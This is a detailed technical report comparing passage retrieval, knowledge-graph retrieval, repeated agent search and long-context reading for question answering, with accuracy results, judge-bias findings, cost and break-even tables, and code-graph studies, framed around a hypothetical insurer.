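Passage retrieval did best on single-fact questions, and HippoRAG 2 led by about three points on both multi-hop sets. On the multi-hop questions in NovelQA, the two scored within a point of each other.

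On MultiHop-RAG's questions about the order of events, passage retrieval answered 30.7% correctly and HippoRAG 2 answered 49.9%. On its unanswerable questions, where the right response is that the documents don't contain enough information, passage retrieval scored 96.0%, HippoRAG 2 85.7% and global search only 19.3%. An agent that works from summaries, as global search does, may well name the seller of a policy even if nobody recorded who sold it.

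Triples without their source text did badly on HotpotQA, with an F1 of 25.0, mainly because only 65.8% of the answers appeared as entities in the extracted graph. For about a third of the questions, no search of the triples could have found the answer.

The methods also succeeded on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, only local graph search was right on 13.6% of questions, and only passage retrieval was right on 11.6%. When Han and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama the evidence from both methods, it did 6.4% better than with the best single method. Having a model classify each question as "fact" or "reasoning" and send it to one method gave an improvement of only 1.1%.

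Part of the graph's lead came from giving the model more text. On MultiHop-RAG, local graph search supplied about 9,800 tokens per question and passage retrieval about 3,600. When passage retrieval supplied as much text as the graph, its accuracy with the larger Llama rose from 65.8% to 71.0%, against 71.2% for the graph. The overall lead almost disappeared, but the graph kept a five-point lead on questions about the order of events. Han and colleagues conclude that length alone can't explain the differences between the methods, which is true for those questions.

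The larger model's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.1% when GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o-mini. The smaller Llama gained nothing from the better graph.

### Letting the agent search again

An agent that can search repeatedly might not need a graph, since it can read the policy number on a claim form and then search for that number. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* with their RAGSearch benchmark. They connected the same agents to passage retrieval and to five graph-based methods, including HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG. The agents ran mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and received the top five results of each search.

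The benchmark has four agents. Search-o1 lets the model decide when to search and condenses each result before continuing. GraphSearch can search both passages and graphs. It splits the question into smaller ones and checks whether it has enough evidence before answering. Search-R1 searches passages, while Graph-R1 searches graphs. Both learned when to search through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

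Fan and colleagues used three sets of general questions and three of multi-hop questions, and counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer. The table averages their results for each kind of question. For each set, the graph score comes from whichever of the five methods did best on that set.

| Agent | Passages, multi-hop | Best graph, multi-hop | Graph's lead, multi-hop | Graph's lead, general |
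| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, one search | 25.2% | 52.4% | 27.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Search-o1 | 25.3% | 46.9% | 21.6 points | 1.1 points |
| GraphSearch | 33.0% | 64.6% | 31.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Search-R1 and Graph-R1 | 27.9% | 53.5% | 25.6 points | 1.1 points |

On general questions, a graph made little difference except with GraphSearch. On multi-hop questions, the graph's lead over passage retrieval averaged 26.6 points across the two untrained agents, almost the same as with a single search. Fan and colleagues write that repeated search narrows the gap, but their results only partly support this. Search-o1 narrowed it only because its graph score fell while its passage score barely moved. GraphSearch widened it, raising the passage score by eight points and the graph score by twelve.

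Repeated search did worse than a single search on Musique, which was the hardest multi-hop set for passage retrieval whichever agent was used. Passage retrieval answered 21.0% of the questions with one search, and between 12.6% and 14.4% when an agent searched repeatedly.

Choosing the best graph method for each dataset makes graphs look slightly better than they are, but HippoRAG 2 was the best or nearly the best on every multi-hop dataset with the untrained agents. The other graph methods were less reliable. For example, with Search-o1 on HotpotQA, both RAPTOR and Microsoft GraphRAG scored below passage retrieval.

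Fan and colleagues also found that the graph helped larger models less. Across four question sets, the trained agents' average lead with the graph over passages fell from 14.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model to 9.8 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. More than half of that drop came from Natural Questions, where the larger model did better with passages than with the graph. On the two multi-hop sets, the lead fell only from 22.9 to 20.1 points. Some of the 7-billion scores also differ by more than four points from the main results for the same agents, which is nearly as large as the 4.9-point drop in the average lead.

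With the untrained Search-o1, increasing the model's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters reduced the graph's average lead from 7.8 to 7.2 points, but on Musique the lead grew from 19.8 to 23.4 points. The evidence that larger models don't need a graph is therefore weak, at least for questions that need several linked facts.

### What is wrong with the 27 points

In RAGSearch, passage retrieval searched all of Wikipedia as it stood in 2018, while Fan and colleagues built the graphs from the passages that come with each test question. The graphs therefore covered a much smaller collection that already contained the relevant passages and a few others.

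Han and colleagues also used HotpotQA, with a model of about the same size as RAGSearch's and graphs built by the same model, but they gave every method the same text. Their best graph method led by 3.0 points of F1, compared with 13.6 in RAGSearch with a single search. The studies also differ in how many passages the model received, so the comparison is rough, but most of the larger gap probably comes from the unequal text in RAGSearch.

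A check on HotpotQA doesn't fit this explanation well. Search-o1 found the needed evidence about equally often with passage retrieval (79.4%) and with HippoRAG 2 (80.3%), but it answered 33.7% of the questions correctly with passage retrieval and 42.4% with HippoRAG 2. If Wikipedia's size were the whole problem, passage retrieval should have found the evidence less often. Perhaps the irrelevant passages that came with the evidence confused a small model.

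The scoring method also favored the graphs. A response that names three salespeople counts as correct if one of them is Agent 2, which gives long answers an advantage, whereas F1 penalizes the extra words. With a single search, the graph trailed by more than 11 points of F1 on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, another general set. With Search-o1 on HotpotQA, repeated search nearly doubled the score for passages and closed most of the gap, leaving the graph 2.5 points ahead. On Musique, however, the graph's lead with Search-o1 was 19.6 points of F1, about the same as under the other score.

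F1 can also mislead, because it gives a correct answer a lower score if it contains extra words. GraphSearch was the strongest agent when any mention of the answer counted, but its F1 was below 15 on every set, probably because it writes long answers. A company that tests its own agent should check whether the answer is correct instead of counting matching words.

The agents were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Search-o1 made only about two searches per question on HotpotQA. In one printed transcript, it was asked whether a mosque and a mansion in Istanbul are in the same neighborhood, and it searched for the mosque but not the mansion before correctly answering "No". A current agent would be more likely to look up both buildings and to notice when a search had failed. This should help passage retrieval most, because a graph search already links the documents, but none of the four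 agents ran on a model strong enough to test that prediction.

More recent figures come from two vendors, which give less detail and sell the methods that did better. Microsoft (2025) reports that a search engine that plans several queries and follows chains of information across documents made responses to multi-hop questions up to 36% more relevant than a single search did. That supports repeated search, although 36% is the best case. Neo4j's *Independent study* describes a test that Neo4j sponsored and the UK's National Innovation Centre for Data ran. Agents with both a graph and passage search were 80% more "truthful" than agents with passage search alone, and answered more than twice as many questions.

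### Questions that need every fact

Passage retrieval has a more basic problem with counting, since the model receives only the few top-ranked passages. Even without that limit, a search must find every relevant fact to get the count right, and the chance of doing so drops quickly as the number of facts rises.

In Microsoft's test on company filings, passage retrieval found 72.0% of the needed facts on average but found all of them for only 26.8% of questions. A gap this large can arise when a question needs several facts. If a search has a 72% chance of finding each of four facts, independently of the others, its chance of finding all four is 0.72⁴, or 27%.

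Microsoft's results by question type show where the graph helped. The last column gives the smallest number of questions that could produce the published percentages.

| Kind of question | Graph, correct | Passage retrieval, correct | Questions implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting and calculating | 100% | 17.6% | 17 |
| Patterns and outliers | 100% | 44.4% | 9 |
| Source tracing | 100% | 28.6% | 7 |
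| Negative claims | 83.3% | 0% | 6 |
| Gaps and differences | 75.0% | 50.0% | 4 |
| Shared connections | 66.7% | 33.3% | 3 |

These add up to 46 questions, of which the graph answered 43 and passage retrieval 12. The difference on counting is too large to be luck, but the difference on shared connections could be only two questions answered against one. Microsoft also chose kinds of question that suit a graph, so the overall figure of 93.5% is weak evidence of how well a graph would answer everyday questions.

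The result on negative claims, such as which product a filing says a rule does not cover, is surprising because careless extraction tends to get negation wrong. It suggests that a graph can handle negation if its ontology includes a way to represent it.

Graphs miss facts too, and the chance of a complete count falls as the number of facts grows. In Chepurova and colleagues' extraction test, the best graph returned 88% of the facts that the software looked for. If 12 letters mentioned empty houses and the insurer's graph captured each one independently with that probability, it would hold all 12 only about 22% of the time (0.88¹²). Microsoft's graph did far better and returned all the evidence for 95.7% of questions. An insurer with untidy letters should measure how often its own graph captures such facts before trusting any count.

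*How knowledge graphs work in Foundry IQ* (Baeke, 2026) describes an independent trial of the same Microsoft product. Baeke created 246 documents for a fictional consultancy. The software split them into 628 passages, from which a language model extracted about 3,100 triples, or roughly five per passage. A small app runs each question through both passage retrieval and the graph.

To answer Baeke's example question, "How many projects has Amira worked on?", a graph query counts the "workedOn" edges that leave Amira's node, regardless of which documents mention the projects. The count is correct only if the ontology defines what working on a project means. Baeke defines the relation to cover consultants and subcontractors on the delivery team, and instructs the model never to use it for a customer's employees. Without that instruction, the model might add an edge for a client who attended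 the project meetings.

Amira must also have a single node. Baeke gave the software a list of known people and projects to match names against. Without such a list, "Amira" and "Amira El Idrissi" become two entities, each with only some of her projects. Every triple links to its source passage, so a person can check the edges used in a count.

Invented documents are useful for a trial because the tester can know every correct answer in advance. But they tend to be tidier than real files, so the insurer would need to repeat the trial on its own letters.

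### Themes, and models as judges

Questions about themes have no single right answer, so researchers usually ask a language model which of two answers is better. Edge and colleagues used this method when they found that global search gave broader answers than passage retrieval. Later work has shown that the model's choice depends heavily on how the researcher presents the answers.

Han and colleagues asked two models to compare summaries of meetings written from passages with summaries written from local graph search. They ran each comparison in both orders. This is how often each judge preferred the graph's summary:

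| Judge and criterion | Graph's summary shown first | Graph's summary shown second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, covers the details | 97% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, gives a broad view | 91% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, covers the details | 44% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4, gives a broad view | 62% | 38% |

When GPT-4o judged detail, the graph's summary won by a wide margin if it was shown first and lost by a wide margin if it was shown second. GPT-5.4's verdict on detail depended less on the order, and it preferred the summary written from passages either way. On breadth, GPT-5.4 picked whichever summary came first 62% of the time.

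Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, found the same problem and two others. They ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had a model compare the two sets of answers, which should have produced a tie. One set won 90% to 10% because its answers were longer and came first. Four other judging models made the same mistake.

Length alone has a large effect on the share of wins. For answers of about 200 tokens with similar content, an extra 25 tokens produced a gap of more than 50 percentage points. Results also vary by chance. When the team repeated one comparison five times with order and length controlled, each method won twice and one round was a tie.

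The questions in earlier tests were also poor. Researchers had generated them from the openings and endings of documents, which for a Harry Potter novel produced questions such as how to predict box-office success. Zeng and colleagues instead had a model write questions from selected nodes, edges and larger pieces of a graph, together with the original text behind them. Forty people rated, on a five-point scale, how well the text could answer each question, and the new questions averaged 4.40, compared with 2.92 for the old ones.

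To make the judging fairer, the team took these steps:

1. They had the system with the shorter answer write it again at the length of the longer one, and discarded the pair if the lengths still differed by more than ten words.
2. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders.
3. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on four criteria instead of picking a winner, and equal totals counted as a tie.
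4. They repeated the whole comparison 25 times and reported the spread of results.

On a collection of agriculture textbooks, LightRAG's developers had reported that it beat passage retrieval on 66.7% of questions. Under the fairer procedure, it won 39.1%. Some of the drop comes from ties, which the original test did not allow, but passage retrieval was slightly ahead of LightRAG across the three collections. FastGraphRAG, which ranks the contents of its graph with PageRank, did best, followed by Microsoft GraphRAG. Both beat passage retrieval by less than ten points. Graphs generally helped more on larger collections.

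These modest leads may be a little high, because questions written from a graph probably favor systems that search graphs. GPT-4o-mini also wrote and judged the answers. But if the questions did favor graphs, LightRAG's loss to passage retrieval is more striking.

That loss also affects how to read newer results. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Cao, 2026) describes EffiRAG, which uses a graph only to locate passages and then answers from the original text. On 120 open-ended questions about textbooks from the same benchmark, EffiRAG's answer was preferred on 93 and LightRAG's on 7. This favors answering from the original text over relying on descriptions in the graph. It doesn't show that EffiRAG beats passage retrieval, since LightRAG may not beat it either.

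The results of global search depend on how broad the questions are. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare answers from global search and passage retrieval, and averaged its choices over both orders of showing the answers. It preferred global search for breadth in 57% of cases on one set of questions and 54% on another, but for coverage of detail in only 3% and 8%. Most of these questions concerned particular people or events, whereas Edge and colleagues asked about whole collections. An insurer that wants the main complaints across a year of letters is closer to Edge and colleagues' case, but it should not expect global search to get the details of any one claim right.

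For questions about themes, Microsoft measured how much of the needed evidence each method found, rather than which answers were preferred. Its topic graph, which groups documents into a hierarchy of subjects, found up to 13.2 percentage points more of that evidence than embedding search did.

### Reading everything

Long context removes the risk that a search misses a letter, but the model can still overlook relevant sentences among everything else it reads. Anthropic's engineers described a gradual loss of recall as the context grows, but a company has to test current models on its own documents to find out how much accuracy they lose at a given length.

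None of the tests described so far gave a model the entire collection. Han and colleagues used LongBench-v2, a benchmark for reasoning over long documents, but only to compare retrieval methods. On questions that span several documents, passage retrieval scored 35.1% and HippoRAG 2 scored 40.3%. On questions about single documents, passage retrieval scored 37.5%, HippoRAG 2 33.8% and RAPTOR 41.2%. The answering model read only about 2% as much text as the software had indexed, so these scores don't show how well a model could do with the full documents.

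The experiment with equal amounts of text gives limited evidence about longer contexts. When passage retrieval supplied nearly three times as much text, the larger Llama's accuracy rose from 25.7% to 43.7% on questions about the order of events, but fell from 91.4% to 88.7% on unanswerable questions. The extra text gave the model more evidence, but also slightly more material for unsupported answers. Both contexts were under 10,000 tokens, and the effect could be quite different at a million.

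Long context makes most sense when software can pick out a complete, fairly small set of documents without guessing. Everything on claim C-9 might come to 60 pages, or about 24,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimate. The insurer can fetch that file by claim number and give the model all of it, so the flood exclusion stays next to the cover it limits and the words "has not repaired" stay next to the plumber's name. A year of letters from all customers may not fit, and even if it did, an accurate count would depend on the model not skipping any, so it would be wise for the agent to list each matching letter before giving a total.

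### Trying the options on your own questions

Published scores differ so much with the setup that a company should run its own comparison before it builds a large graph.

1. **Collect real questions.** Take them from emails, search logs and the people who will use the agent, and label each as a single fact, multi-hop, count or theme. Include some that the documents can't answer. Have someone who knows the files write the correct answer and note which documents support it.

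2. **Choose a sample of documents.** It should contain all the supporting documents and many times as many others, including near misses such as other claims for burst pipes. Every method must search this same sample, to avoid the flaw in RAGSearch.

3. **Set up the simple options first.** Start with passage retrieval that combines embeddings with keyword ranking, because claim numbers need exact matches. Then let an agent search repeatedly with the same tools. Add long context for questions whose documents fit. Build a graph for the sample last, and test it both alone and together with the passages.

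4. **Keep the rest equal.** Use the model that the company intends to deploy for every option, and give each option a similar limit on how much it may read. Run every question at least three times, since answers vary.

5. **Score each kind of question in its own way.** A person or simple program can check facts and counts against the written answers. For themes, have people compare some of the answers, and if a model judges the rest, show it both orders, match the lengths and allow ties.

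6. **Look at why each failure happened.** The fact may be missing from the graph, the search may have missed it, or the model may have misread it. A better search doesn't help if extraction lost the fact, and a graph doesn't help if the model had the right letter and misunderstood it.

The number of questions limits how small a difference the test can detect. Suppose only one of two methods is right on about a quarter of questions, split about evenly between them, as in Han and colleagues' comparison on MultiHop-RAG. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is then roughly √(0.25/*n*) for *n* questions, or five percentage points for 100 questions and 2.5 for 400. A three-point lead, typical of a graph on multi-hop questions, would be too small to distinguish from chance in a test of 100 questions, while 20 would be enough to detect an 80-point lead on counting questions.

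How much a graph helps overall depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 70% of the insurer's questions ask for single facts, 20% are multi-hop and 10% are counts. Compared with passage retrieval, a graph scores 3 points lower on single facts, 3 points higher on multi-hop questions and 60 points higher on counts. Using the graph for everything would add 0.7 × (−3) + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 60, or 4.5 points overall. Using it only for counts, and passage retrieval for the rest, would add 6 points. The insurer could then also build a much smaller graph, with just the claims, houses, dates and tenancies that people want to count.

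## Counting tokens and money

A few points of accuracy may be worth a great deal to an insurer or almost nothing, depending on their price. Vendors usually quote the tokens that a model reads per question. A graph also costs money to build and to keep up to date, so a buyer needs all three figures:

```
total = building + questions × cost per question + updates
```

Passage retrieval requires embedding the documents, which *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of passage retrieval with long context, prices at $0.02 per million tokens. Building a graph usually means having a language model read every passage and write out triples, which costs far more. Long context requires no preparation, but the model reads the whole collection for every question. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for choosing among retrieval methods, spreads the cost of building a graph over all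 the questions people ask.

### When a graph pays for itself

Fan and colleagues measured what five graphs cost to build with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and how much text each graph supplied per question from Natural Questions. The last two columns below are based on a collection of a million tokens and an answering model that charges $1 per million input tokens, both of which are assumptions.

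| Method | Cost to build | Tokens read per question | Cheaper than sending everything from | Same, if cached text costs a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinearRAG | $0 | 4,600 | 1st question | 1st question |
| HippoRAG 2 | $2.85 | 3,229 | 3rd | 30th |
| HyperGraphRAG, whose edges can join several things at once | $3.93 | 1,680 | 4th | 40th |
| RAPTOR | $6.38 | 814 | 7th | 65th |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | $13.19 | 22,160 | 14th | 170th |

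Sending the whole collection costs $1 per question. HippoRAG 2 costs $2.85 up front and $0.003 per question, so its total cost is lower from the third question on.

The last column accounts for caching. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, because they keep the result of that work for a while. If cached text costs a tenth of the full price, sending everything costs $0.10 per question, and HippoRAG 2 breaks even after 30 questions. Including the first question, which fills the cache at full price, lowers that to 21. The discount applies only while the text stays in the cache, so an insurer whose staff ask one question a day may never get it.

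At the $8 per million input tokens that Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.2, sending the collection once costs more than building the HippoRAG 2 graph with GPT-4o-mini. Long context was also more expensive in the tests in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*. It used about 248,000 input tokens per question at an actual cost of $0.118, while keyword retrieval used about 8,600 and cost $0.0046. The retrieval figure excludes the cost of running the search.

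Passage retrieval is much harder to beat on cost. Fan and colleagues give no token figure for it, so this comparison assumes five passages of 300 tokens each, or 1,500 per question. HippoRAG 2 uses more than twice as many, so its extra cost grows with every question. RAPTOR is the only one of the five systems that uses fewer. It saves 686 tokens per question, worth $0.0007, and recovers its $6.38 upfront cost after about 9,300 questions. Its searches took 8.4 seconds, while the others took about one.

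The result changes if passage retrieval supplies more text. In Han and colleagues' test on MultiHop-RAG, it supplied about 3,600 tokens. Compared with that, HippoRAG 2 would save 371 tokens per question and recover its cost after about 7,700 questions. In Microsoft's test, where the graph used 64.3% fewer tokens, passage retrieval used about 13,200 tokens per question. A company that already retrieves less text can't expect to save as much.

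*Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) reports that its model read 875 tokens per question from the graph, compared with 2,814 from passages, because triples leave out the surrounding prose. Extracting the graph from 51 million characters cost €72.26. At €1 per million tokens, the shorter input would save that amount after about 37,000 questions. The token counts depend on the study's search settings.

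A graph could save more tokens for an agent that searches repeatedly, if it reduces the number of searches, because each new request to the model includes everything found so far. Without caching, two searches of 1,500 tokens use 1,500 + 3,000, or 4,500 tokens, and three use 9,000. If HippoRAG 2 let the agent stop after one search, it would use fewer tokens than two passage searches and break even after about 2,240 questions. But in Fan and colleagues' tests, the graph barely reduced the number of searches. On HotpotQA, Search-o1 made 2.20 searches per question with passages and 2.03 with HippoRAG 2.

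A company may still choose to pay more for better answers. Suppose staff ask 1,000 multi-hop questions about the million-token collection, and HippoRAG 2 answers three more in every hundred correctly, as in Han and colleagues' comparison. The graph costs $2.85 to build and an extra $1.73 to read, so each of the 30 additional correct answers costs about 15 cents.

### A year at the insurer

Suppose that the insurer has 100 million tokens of documents, that staff ask 50,000 questions a year, and that a fifth of the text changes during the year. The collection is too big for any model's context, which leaves retrieval. If building costs grow in proportion to the text and the other assumptions stay the same, the first year looks like this:

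| Method | Building | Updates | Questions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage retrieval | $2 | under $1 | $75 | about $77 |
| LinearRAG | $0 | $0 | $230 | $230 |
| HippoRAG 2 | $285 | $57 | $161 | $503 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | $1,319 | $264 | $1,108 | $2,691 |

The update column assumes that software processes only the changed text. This is optimistic for Microsoft GraphRAG, which may also have to rewrite the summaries of affected groups. LinearRAG's zero covers only payments to model providers, and the insurer would still need a computer to run it.

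Building a graph also takes time. Fan and colleagues needed 1.19 hours per million tokens with HippoRAG 2 and 1.72 hours with Microsoft GraphRAG. At those rates, the insurer would wait five days for the first graph and a week for the second, unless it ran more requests at once.

The table leaves out the cost of people's time, which could easily exceed everything in it. Someone has to write the ontology, check a sample of triples and decide which mentions of Ana Ruiz refer to the same person. Winks estimates in *What Is a Knowledge Graph?* that a dedicated team can take 12 to 18 months to build by hand a graph of more than 50,000 tables, dashboards and other data assets. Winks works for Atlan, which sells a graph that software keeps current, so the estimate may be high. But one week of a specialist's work would cost more than the insurer's whole HippoRAG 2 bill.

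### How much a graph makes the model read

The number of tokens per question varies enormously, even for the same method. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, measured it on questions about novels and about medical guidelines. Their averages for the novels are very different from Fan and colleagues' figures:

| Method | Xiang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
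| Passage retrieval | 879 | not measured |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 | 3,229 |
| RAPTOR | 3,441 | 814 |
| FastGraphRAG | 4,204 | not measured |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 38,707 | 22,160 (mode not stated) |
| LightRAG | 100,832 | not measured |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 331,375 | not measured |

In Fan and colleagues' study, RAPTOR read about half as many tokens as the assumed passage search. In Xiang and colleagues' test, it read about four times as many as the measured passage search. HippoRAG 2 also read more than passage retrieval there, but only 15% more. RAPTOR's break-even point of 9,300 questions therefore holds only for Fan and colleagues' settings.

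Prompts also grow as tasks get harder. Xiang and colleagues write that global search went from 7,800 tokens to 40,000, and that the extra text is often redundant and makes the retrieved material less relevant. However, their own table gives global search an average of 331,375 tokens, which is impossible if the largest prompts had 40,000. The text also gives about 10,000 tokens for LightRAG, a tenth of the table's figure. At $1 per million tokens, a global search costs up to 4 cents if the text is right and an average of 33 cents if the table is. Passage retrieval costs less than a tenth of a cent either way.

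### What the extra money bought in one study

*When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures both cost and quality. The test had 120 questions that required comparing or combining documents, in four subject areas with five documents each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini compared them in pairs, judging each pair in both orders. The cost includes every paid language model call for building and answering, but not for judging. The table compares the other systems with EffiRAG, the team's own graph-based system.

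| System | Total cost | EffiRAG's answer preferred | Other answer preferred | Undecided | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain passage retrieval | $0.139 | 58 | 15 | 47 | 8.4 |
| Embeddings with BM25 | $0.145 | 43 | 21 | 56 | 8.8 |
| HyDE, which searches with a draft answer | $0.194 | 51 | 20 | 49 | 11.8 |
| EffiRAG | $0.408 | | | | 9.7 |
| LightRAG | $0.952 | 93 | 7 | 20 | 7.4 |
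| PathRAG, which retrieves paths through a graph | $0.954 | 39 | 26 | 55 | 13.0 |

EffiRAG cost less than half as much as the other two graph systems and about three times as much as plain retrieval. Adding keyword search to embeddings cost less than a cent and closed some of the gap in quality. EffiRAG's answer was better than that combination's 43 times and worse 21 times, and nearly half of the comparisons had no clear winner. EffiRAG cost $0.263 more than the combination, or about 1.2 cents for each net improvement.

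These questions suit a graph because they draw on several documents. On 300 multi-hop questions with fixed answers, EffiRAG and HippoRAG 2 had similar F1 scores (0.583 and 0.570), and EffiRAG's answers cost less. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is another weak point. Gemini reviewed 80 difficult pairs of answers. GPT-4o-mini had picked the same answer whichever came first in only 23 of them, and Gemini agreed with 17 of those picks.

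Most of the spending that improves quality goes on source text. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a separate, slightly more elaborate system that cost $0.469. Removing the source passages and leaving the model with only the graph's descriptions halved the cost to $0.235, but the judge, which made two decisions per question, preferred the complete system in 195 of 240. Compressing the text instead saved almost as much, and the judge preferred the complete system by 170 decisions to 70. Removing other features, such as query rewriting, made little difference to quality.

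The study also varied how much text EffiRAG gives the model, and compared each setting with what it calls "full-context generation". EffiRAG won 20.8% of the time with about 1,230 tokens and 36.7% with about 2,440, its normal setting. Another 700 tokens raised the win rate by less than one point. The short contexts therefore usually failed to win, but the study never defines the full context. It could be all the documents in a subject area, in which case reading everything beat the graph, or everything the search had collected before trimming, in which case the result concerns only the trimming. The study also gives no cost for the full context, so an insurer can't use this test to choose between a graph and long context.

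When Zhang and colleagues went from five documents per subject to ten, LightRAG's cost rose from $0.952 to $9.799, but doubling again to twenty raised it only to $14.608. They don't explain the first jump, though longer documents would account for it. An estimate based on the number of documents can be several times too high or too low, so counting tokens is safer.

### Cheaper ways to build

Extracting from fewer passages can make a graph cheaper to build. On the larger collections, Zhang and colleagues used a simple program to skip passages that seemed unlikely to contain useful relations. EffiRAG then cost $2.316 with ten documents per subject and $3.238 with twenty, less than a quarter of what LightRAG cost, and its answers were still preferred. On the small collection, however, a related filter kept 45, 24, 4 or 1 of the 68 passages, and quality fell with each reduction.

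Extraction can also be done without a language model. A version of EffiRAG that picks out noun phrases with an ordinary program cost $0.226 in total. It won 26 comparisons against the full version and lost 44, with 50 undecided. LinearRAG extracts no relations, but it trailed HippoRAG 2 by three to seven points on multi-hop questions when Search-o1 did the searching. It also reads 1,371 more tokens per question than HippoRAG 2. At $1 per million tokens, HippoRAG 2 becomes cheaper after about 2,080 questions per million tokens of documents.

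LazyGraphRAG, Microsoft's low-cost variant of GraphRAG, also builds its graph without a language model. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it scored higher than passage retrieval with a second ranking step on complex reasoning questions about novels (49.2% to 42.9%), but lower than passage retrieval on the same kind of question about medical guidelines (47.8% to 58.6%).

A third approach keeps extraction but gives it to a small model. *RAGU* (2026) estimates that building a graph from 100,000 documents costs about $10,000 with Microsoft GraphRAG and about $100 with a compact model trained for the task. LightRAG and HippoRAG 2 are also in the lower price range when they run on similar hardware. Answer accuracy differed by no more than two points across four small extraction models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and a stronger model might benefit more from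 a better graph, as the larger Llama did in Han and colleagues' test.

Using more tokens to build an index sometimes lowers the total. *AtomicRAG* (2026) used 0.70 million more tokens than HippoRAG 2 to index a set of medical texts but 1.66 million fewer to answer the questions. Its total was 4.87 million tokens, compared with 5.83 million for HippoRAG 2, and its accuracy was 8.3 points higher. With only a handful of questions, HippoRAG 2 would have used fewer tokens overall.

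*UniGFM-RAG* (2026) reports that building its graph takes about 4.8 million tokens per 1,000 documents, fewer than LightRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG use. *ContextRAG* (2026) reports using 1,043 times fewer indexing tokens than HiRAG, another graph system, but that figure extrapolates from a HiRAG run that covered only 20 of the 130 tasks and failed while building its graph. Because HiRAG never produced any answers, the comparison doesn't show how the saving affects answer quality.

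### Where "97% fewer tokens" comes from

The best-known claim about tokens is that a graph needs up to 97% fewer than plain passage retrieval, also called "naive RAG". Winks makes this claim for GraphRAG, citing Microsoft's 2024 test on podcast transcripts.

The number is real, but the comparison is a different one. Edge and colleagues answered questions about the whole collection in several ways. One was global search over the graph's top-level summaries. Another ran the same procedure on all the source text, without a graph. This is how much text each method worked through per question:

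| Method | Podcast transcripts | News articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the source text, in batches | 1,014,611 tokens | 1,707,694 tokens |
| Lowest-level summaries | 746,100 | 1,140,266 |
| Top-level summaries | 26,657 | 39,770 |
| Passage retrieval | at most 8,000 | at most 8,000 |

The graph's top-level summaries contain 97.4% fewer tokens than the full podcast transcripts and 97.7% fewer than the news articles. They are still at least three times as long as the 8,000-token context allowed for passage retrieval, and the lowest-level summaries of the podcasts are more than 90 times as long.

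At $1 per million tokens, answering a question about the podcasts costs less than 3 cents with the top-level summaries and just over $1 with the full text. The summaries gave slightly worse answers than the other whole-collection methods, but the judging model still rated their answers above those from passage retrieval for coverage in 72% of comparisons. These prices exclude the cost of building the graph, which took 281 minutes for the podcasts.

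### Graphs of program code

Coding agents are a popular use for knowledge graphs because code already contains named things and relations, such as functions that call other functions and files that import other files. An ordinary parser can extract these links without a language model, so the graph costs almost nothing to build. Whether it saves money depends on how many tokens the agent reads afterwards.

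The makers of these tools report large savings. CodeGraph, a popular tool of this kind, at first advertised 59% fewer tokens and a 35% lower cost. After new measurements in August 2026, it raised those figures to 62% and 44%, and reported 88% fewer tool calls. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) reports that an agent using its graph needed about 1,000 tokens per question, compared with 10,000 for an agent that reads files, and achieved 90% of that agent's quality. The file-reading agent did better when a question needed the full source code, which this graph leaves out on purpose.

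Some claimed savings depend on a weak baseline. Graphify advertises a 71.5-fold saving, but pantheon-org's *Benchmark repro guide* points out that the comparison is with an agent that reads all of about 52 files, roughly 123,000 tokens, for a single question. The token counts are estimates, and Graphify's makers chose the example. An agent that used keyword search first would read far fewer tokens, so the saving would be smaller.

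CodeGraph's test consisted of one question about the architecture of each of seven codebases. Most programming work involves longer tasks, such as fixing a bug, in which the agent also edits files and runs tests. cgh, another code graph, is advertised as using 203 times less context for one lookup, but according to its own page, "on a whole ticket the bill stays the same".

Two independent studies measured whole tasks. *How Should Agents See Code?* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, running on the small model Haiku 4.5, with five kinds of map, one at a time. The first four showed which definitions a file contains, which functions call which, which files import which, and what the documentation covers. The fifth combined all four.

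| Task | Tokens without a map | Change with a map | Seconds without | Seconds with | Success without | Success with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the faulty file in the Linux kernel | 1.01 million | 25% to 39% fewer | 67 | 82 to 106 | 71.7% | 75.7% to 82.9% |
| Repair a program | 3.12 million | 17% to 26% fewer | 269 | 194 to 209 | 49.0% | 44.3% to 50.6% |
| Fix a security flaw | 0.68 million | 10% fewer to 2% more | 66 | 136 to 290 | 28.9% | 25.3% to 34.3% |
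| Write a test that reproduces a bug | 1.67 million | 1% to 12% more | 161 | 170 to 201 | 44.7% | 37.9% to 47.8% |

The first task, finding faults, counts as a success if the right file is among the agent's ten guesses. The maps helped most there because the task was only to find something, and the agent almost stopped opening files. In program repair, the agent often found the right place with the map but then wrote a wrong fix. Writing a test depends mainly on choosing the right check, so the map mostly added reading. The combined map was the safest choice for finding faults. With it, the agent found 17 files that it had missed without a map, and still found every file that it had found without one.

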